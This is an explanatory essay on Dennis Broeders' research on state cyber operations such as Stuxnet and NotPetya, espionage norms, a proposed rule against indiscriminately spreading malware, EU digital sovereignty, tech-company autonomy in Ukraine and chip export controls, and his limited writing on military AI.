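In the lecture, on 31 March 2023, Broeders started from five well-known operations.

| Operation | What the attackers did | Suspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2009–2010) | Made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant spin out of control | United States and Israel |
| US Office of Personnel Management (2015) | Stole the files of millions of federal employees with security clearances | China |
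| US presidential election (2016) | Leaked hacked material that hurt the Democrats, and posed online as American citizens | Russia |
| NotPetya (2017) | Released malware that looked like ransomware but made computers useless, causing damage of about $10 billion | Russia |
| SolarWinds (revealed in 2020) | Hid malware in a company's software updates to enter its customers' networks | Russia |

Intelligence agencies allegedly carried out all five in peacetime, but only the personnel-office breach and SolarWinds look like espionage in the ordinary sense of secretly gathering information. The others were sabotage or political interference. Scholars disagree about whether such covert action counts as intelligence at all. Mark Stout and Michael Warner, two former American national security professionals, say that intelligence is whatever intelligence agencies do. Broeders calls this a tautology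 and sees a danger in it, because anything the agencies get away with then becomes part of their job.

Broeders interprets what journalists, security companies and governments have said about these operations and did no new investigation of his own. Secrecy limits what can be proved from such cases. They are public because somebody noticed them, often after they had done great damage, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many less conspicuous operations there are for each one like NotPetya. Governments also tend to withhold part of the evidence when they name a culprit. The five cases show what agencies can do and are sometimes willing to do, but they are a poor guide to what agencies usually do.

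### Four changes in intelligence work

Broeders argues that digital technology has changed intelligence in four ways. One is scale. A hacker can copy terabytes, far more than a spy could photograph after breaking into an embassy. Disinformation and sabotage can also reach far more people than before. But scale alone doesn't seem to bother the agencies much. James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence at the time of the personnel-office breach, said that one almost had to salute the Chinese and that the Americans would have done the same.

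Digital operations are also more ambiguous. A power company that finds a foreign intruder in its network cannot tell at first whether the intruder wants to copy documents or is preparing to switch off the electricity, because both operations begin with getting in and moving around. The company learns which it is only when the intruder exports data or plants destructive code. A government that assumes the worst may overreact. Broeders admits that scholars have not settled whether this ambiguity leads to escalation or only to uncertainty.

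The other two changes he identifies affect people outside the conflict. Agencies now break into systems through flaws in commercial software, so the "attack surface", meaning everything an attacker can use as a way in, includes products that ordinary citizens and companies depend on. He had made much the same point about the public core of the internet. Insecurity also "trickles down", because other states and criminals can copy malware once someone has found it. The US National Security Agency lost a set of hacking tools to a group called the Shadow Brokers, which published them in 2017. One of those tools, EternalBlue, helped NotPetya spread a few months later.

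His argument rests mainly on these two changes. A government might accept the theft of its secrets as a normal part of espionage, but a shipping company or a hospital that loses its computers never agreed to take part.

### Why states say so little

International law has no general ban on espionage, so a cyber operation by an intelligence agency is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the one against intervening in another state's affairs. Most states punish foreign spies under their own criminal law but tolerate espionage in their relations with each other, which Broeders describes as a gentlemen's agreement whose main rule is not to get caught.

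The GGE and the OEWG discussed at length how states should behave in cyberspace, but their reports never mention espionage or intelligence. Broeders says diplomats often exclude the subject explicitly. When governments publicly blame another state for an operation, they call it unacceptable without saying which rule it broke.

Broeders attributes the silence mainly to power. Large states want room to do what they think necessary. Small states have more to gain from predictable rules, but by going along with the silence they help large states stretch the limits. In Leiden University's *The spy elephant in the room*, an interview from the week of the lecture, he adds that large states usually become interested in regulation only when others have caught up and they become victims themselves. EU Cyber Direct's *Research seminar cyber espionage*, a page about an expert meeting that Leiden organised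 in November 2022, mentions a more practical reason, which is that outsiders cannot always see the full extent of what happens.

### Breaking the silence, and the case for keeping it

Broeders wants states to shrink the legal grey zone by agreeing which operations are legitimate. The limits could depend on an operation's scale, its targets and the risk of unintended consequences. Reckless sabotage like NotPetya is his clearest candidate for a ban. Disinformation and leaks are harder, because most of what people call foreign influence operations is not illegal.

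Broeders has one precedent for drawing such a line in public. The Obama administration accepted political espionage as legitimate but condemned China's theft of commercial secrets. The two countries reached an understanding on this, but by most accounts it did not hold for long. The example only partly supports his case, because it shows that a great power was willing to state a norm when it suited its interests, but not that stating one secures lasting compliance.

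He expects progress to begin in small groups of like-minded states, which could also pool what they have learned from supervising their own agencies. He isn't optimistic about the pace, because the principle that states should not intervene in each other's affairs took hundreds of years to get from the writings of lawyers and philosophers into the UN Charter.

The lecture was part of a longer project. Broeders also worked with Camino Kavanagh of King's College London on *Shades of Grey*, an EU Cyber Direct policy brief that grew out of the November 2022 seminar. It describes cyberspace more as a place of constant competition between intelligence agencies than as a battlefield. Broeders's 2024 journal article, *Cyber Intelligence and International Security*, keeps the four changes but separates espionage more clearly from "digital covert action", by which he means sabotage, subversion and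 information operations. It also calls for states to discuss "guardrails" for the agencies. The distinction is useful in diplomacy because a government could discuss limits on sabotage without giving up its right to spy.

There is a serious case for saying nothing. During the Cold War, many people believed that contests between intelligence agencies helped keep the superpowers from open war. A government that can pretend not to know who attacked it is under less pressure to retaliate. Ordinary spying can also calm a nervous government by showing it that its rival is not about to attack. Explicit rules might also restrict the states that obey them, and a ban on one kind of sabotage could look like permission for the other kinds.

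Broeders answers that Cold War restraint may have depended on a world with two blocs, and that secrets are much harder to keep now. Duroy, in *The Intelligence Community as a Normative Actor*, likewise argues that international law is becoming more relevant to intelligence agencies because they can no longer count on complete secrecy. He also thinks silence does not restrain the agencies, because if nobody objects to what the most aggressive states do, their practice becomes the norm.

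He seems right about sabotage that spreads to bystanders. His argument is weaker for classic espionage, because it does less harm to outsiders and silence about it may still help keep the peace.

### A rule for malware that spreads

Two years before the lecture, Broeders and two Leiden colleagues had proposed a rule for cases like NotPetya. Their conference paper *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) proposes that states should design their cyber operations so that they do not cause indiscriminate damage. In war, the law already requires attackers to distinguish between military and civilian targets. But governments did not treat NotPetya as a use of force, so this law gave them no easy way to condemn it.

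Lawyers normally treat whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature and whether someone used it indiscriminately as separate questions. Kaminska and colleagues argue that the two questions merge for malware that spreads by itself, because its designers decide beforehand what it will do. The researchers therefore want governments to review the design before launch. Afterwards, outsiders can take the malware apart and judge whether its makers tried to limit the damage.

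They test the method on two operations from the table. NotPetya's makers hid it in an update of M.E.Doc, accounting software that organisations across Ukraine used to file their taxes. The malware then stole passwords from computer memory and exploited a flaw in Windows to move from machine to machine. The code did not check whether a computer was a target before destroying its data. The shipping company Maersk alone lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers.

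Stuxnet also spread beyond its target, the Natanz plant. Its makers infected five of the plant's contractors, and it eventually reached more than 100,000 computers worldwide. But it caused damage only where a particular type of industrial controller was connected to equipment running at the frequencies used at Natanz. The energy company Chevron had Stuxnet on its systems and suffered no harm. By this standard, Stuxnet complied with the proposed norm, while NotPetya broke it.

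The comparison shows that the code can show how much care its designers took, but the two cases are at opposite extremes. SolarWinds would have been a harder test, because the attackers also entered many networks through a software update, most likely to spy rather than destroy. The norm deliberately leaves out the distinction between lawful and unlawful targets, so precise malware that disabled a single hospital would not violate it, though it could violate other norms. And since states would review their own operations in secret, outsiders could check the result only after an attack, and only if they found the code.

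Kaminska and colleagues cite concerns about automated operations that Switzerland, Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands raised in the OEWG as evidence that states wanted such a norm. The Dutch statement is weaker evidence than the others because Broeders was advising the Dutch delegation at the time. The OEWG left the subject out of its agreed report and moved it to the chair's summary. The subject reappears in Herpig's (2025) guide for operators and decision-makers, *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, which lists a lack or loss of operational control among seven red flags.

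Reported Dutch involvement in Stuxnet complicates Broeders's later claim about small states. Kaminska and colleagues cite a 2019 investigation by the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk, who reported that a mole working for Dutch intelligence had helped get the malware into Natanz. The Netherlands may benefit from clearer rules in general, but its agencies have apparently also benefited from the grey zone.

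### European sovereignty and the power of companies

Agreements between states have limited effect when private companies, many of them American, own the networks and software. Broeders has studied this problem with several co-authors, first from the European Union's perspective.

"Digital sovereignty" and "strategic autonomy" are EU terms for being able to make one's own choices about technology and security. Broeders, Csernatoni and colleagues (2022), in the report *Digital Sovereignty*, found that the terms covered everything from citizens' fundamental rights to economic vulnerabilities and military concerns. Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska (2023), in *In Search of Digital Sovereignty and Strategic Autonomy*, examine how the EU uses the terms and turns them into policy, and find tensions between protecting rights, keeping markets free and competing with other powers.

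They trace these tensions to a mismatch in the EU's powers. The EU is strong as a market and a regulator, and can make foreign companies follow its data rules if they want European customers, but its mandate and means in foreign policy are limited. For example, if Brussels wants to keep out a supplier because it distrusts the supplier's government, it has to use economic powers for a security purpose, which is hard to reconcile with its commitment to open markets. The explanation is convincing for the EU's language and laws, but these cannot show whether Europe has become any less dependent on foreign technology.

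In *Digital corporate autonomy*, Broeders, Sukumar and two colleagues (2025) argue that large technology companies can choose whether to support, resist or bargain with governments. They attribute this autonomy to the infrastructure the companies control and to the growing use of informal deals in international politics, in which companies can take part. They disagree with the popular theory of "weaponised interdependence", in which states use their authority over central points in global networks to spy on rivals or cut them off, and companies have little will of their own.

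Their first case is the war in Ukraine. Microsoft moved Ukrainian government data into its cloud for free, a service worth an estimated $540 million, and Amazon supplied portable storage devices that officials could use to carry government records out of the country. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplied software that uses AI to help commanders choose targets. As far as Broeders and his co-authors could tell, the US government had not asked Microsoft or Amazon for this help.

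Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, provides the best evidence. Ukrainian forces depended on it for communication at the front. In 2022 Musk refused to switch it on along the coast of Crimea, which kept Ukraine from using it to attack the Russian fleet with drones. Elsewhere, Ukrainian troops found that it did not work beyond the front lines. A US defence official recalled the Pentagon's alarm that Musk could turn the service off at any moment. In this case, a company clearly made a military decision that a government would have liked to make. Microsoft and Amazon are weaker evidence, because they did what Washington would probably have wanted anyway.

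The second case is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to restrict exports of chip technology to China. ASML said it would comply, but only with the letter of the agreement, and Chinese customers hurried to buy older machines before the Dutch rules took effect. The company also had leverage over the Dutch government, which in 2024 set aside $2.5 billion for the region around ASML's headquarters, partly to keep it from moving operations abroad.

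No text of the three-country agreement is public. Broeders and colleagues infer that it exists from press reports citing unnamed officials and from the export controls that Japan and the Netherlands introduced in the following months. Without a text, it is hard to know what ASML changed. The company lobbied and bargained, but it also accepted the Dutch controls, and the United States later tightened its own.

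One weakness of the concept is that almost any behaviour fits it, since a company can show autonomy by defying a government or by choosing to comply. The four also call the digital sector a best-case scenario for finding corporate autonomy, much as Broeders chose "most likely" countries for his dissertation, and both choices limit how far the findings can be generalised. They show that some very powerful companies act independently, which is enough to correct a theory that ignores companies but provides little evidence about ordinary firms.

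They end by warning Western governments that applause for companies that took Ukraine's side will make it harder to object when a company picks a side in a less clear-cut war.

### What he has said about AI

Broeders has said little about AI outside his joint publications. In the 2021 interview he listed it among the technologies in which every country wants to be first. In the inaugural lecture he asked how AI will affect conflict, and how states will balance their wish to use it for military advantage with their interest in governing it responsibly. He left both questions for later research and referred to a 2023 book on AI and conflict in cyberspace that he had edited with four colleagues.

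In the 2021 paper on malware, which Broeders co-wrote, Kaminska and colleagues distinguish automation, in which software follows fixed instructions, from autonomy, in which it could react to new circumstances by itself. They call the debate about AI-enabled cyber attacks "relatively overhyped", because existing automation was good enough for most attackers. This judgement, which they took from a 2020 think-tank report, was about the tools of the time and no longer describes what AI can do. More capable AI is also a problem for their proposed norm. A review before launch works if the malware's design determines what it will do, but if an AI system chooses its own route and targets along the way, reviewers cannot predict its behaviour from the design in the same way.

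*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with AI and war. It collects five essays from a seminar in The Hague in May 2024, and Broeders co-wrote only the introduction, with Raluca Csernatoni and Lise Andersen. The three argue that hype, commercial interests and rivalry between states make military AI look inevitable, and that polished images of it hide the violence of war. They worry that armies and companies treat war zones as laboratories and put off the moral questions. They also doubt that keeping a human "in the loop" guarantees real control over weapons when people and software share the decisions.

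The essays themselves give the views of their individual authors:

- Marijn Hoijtink argues that constant experimentation with weapons in Ukraine blurs the line between developing a technology and using it in war.
- Ingvild Bode argues that software changes how soldiers decide, for example because they trust its advice too readily or lose skills they no longer practise.
- Csernatoni describes an "AI Empire" of technology companies and states, and considers claims about imminent superintelligence speculative.
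- Jon Lindsay uses Homer's *Iliad* to argue that anger, loyalty and rivalry will shape how people use military AI.
- Elke Schwarz argues that talk of an AI apocalypse gives technology leaders the authority of prophets and crowds out democratic debate.

In the introduction, Broeders and his two co-authors endorse a milder version of Schwarz's point, that stories of salvation and doom can hide the interests of those who tell them. Quotations from executives and investors in the essays support this claim about power reasonably well. The claim doesn't settle whether the dangers are real, since a company can profit from a true warning.

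Broeders does not appear to have published a position on AI alignment or on humans losing control of advanced AI. As of May 2026, Leiden's list of his publications had no title on either subject and nothing newer than 2025.
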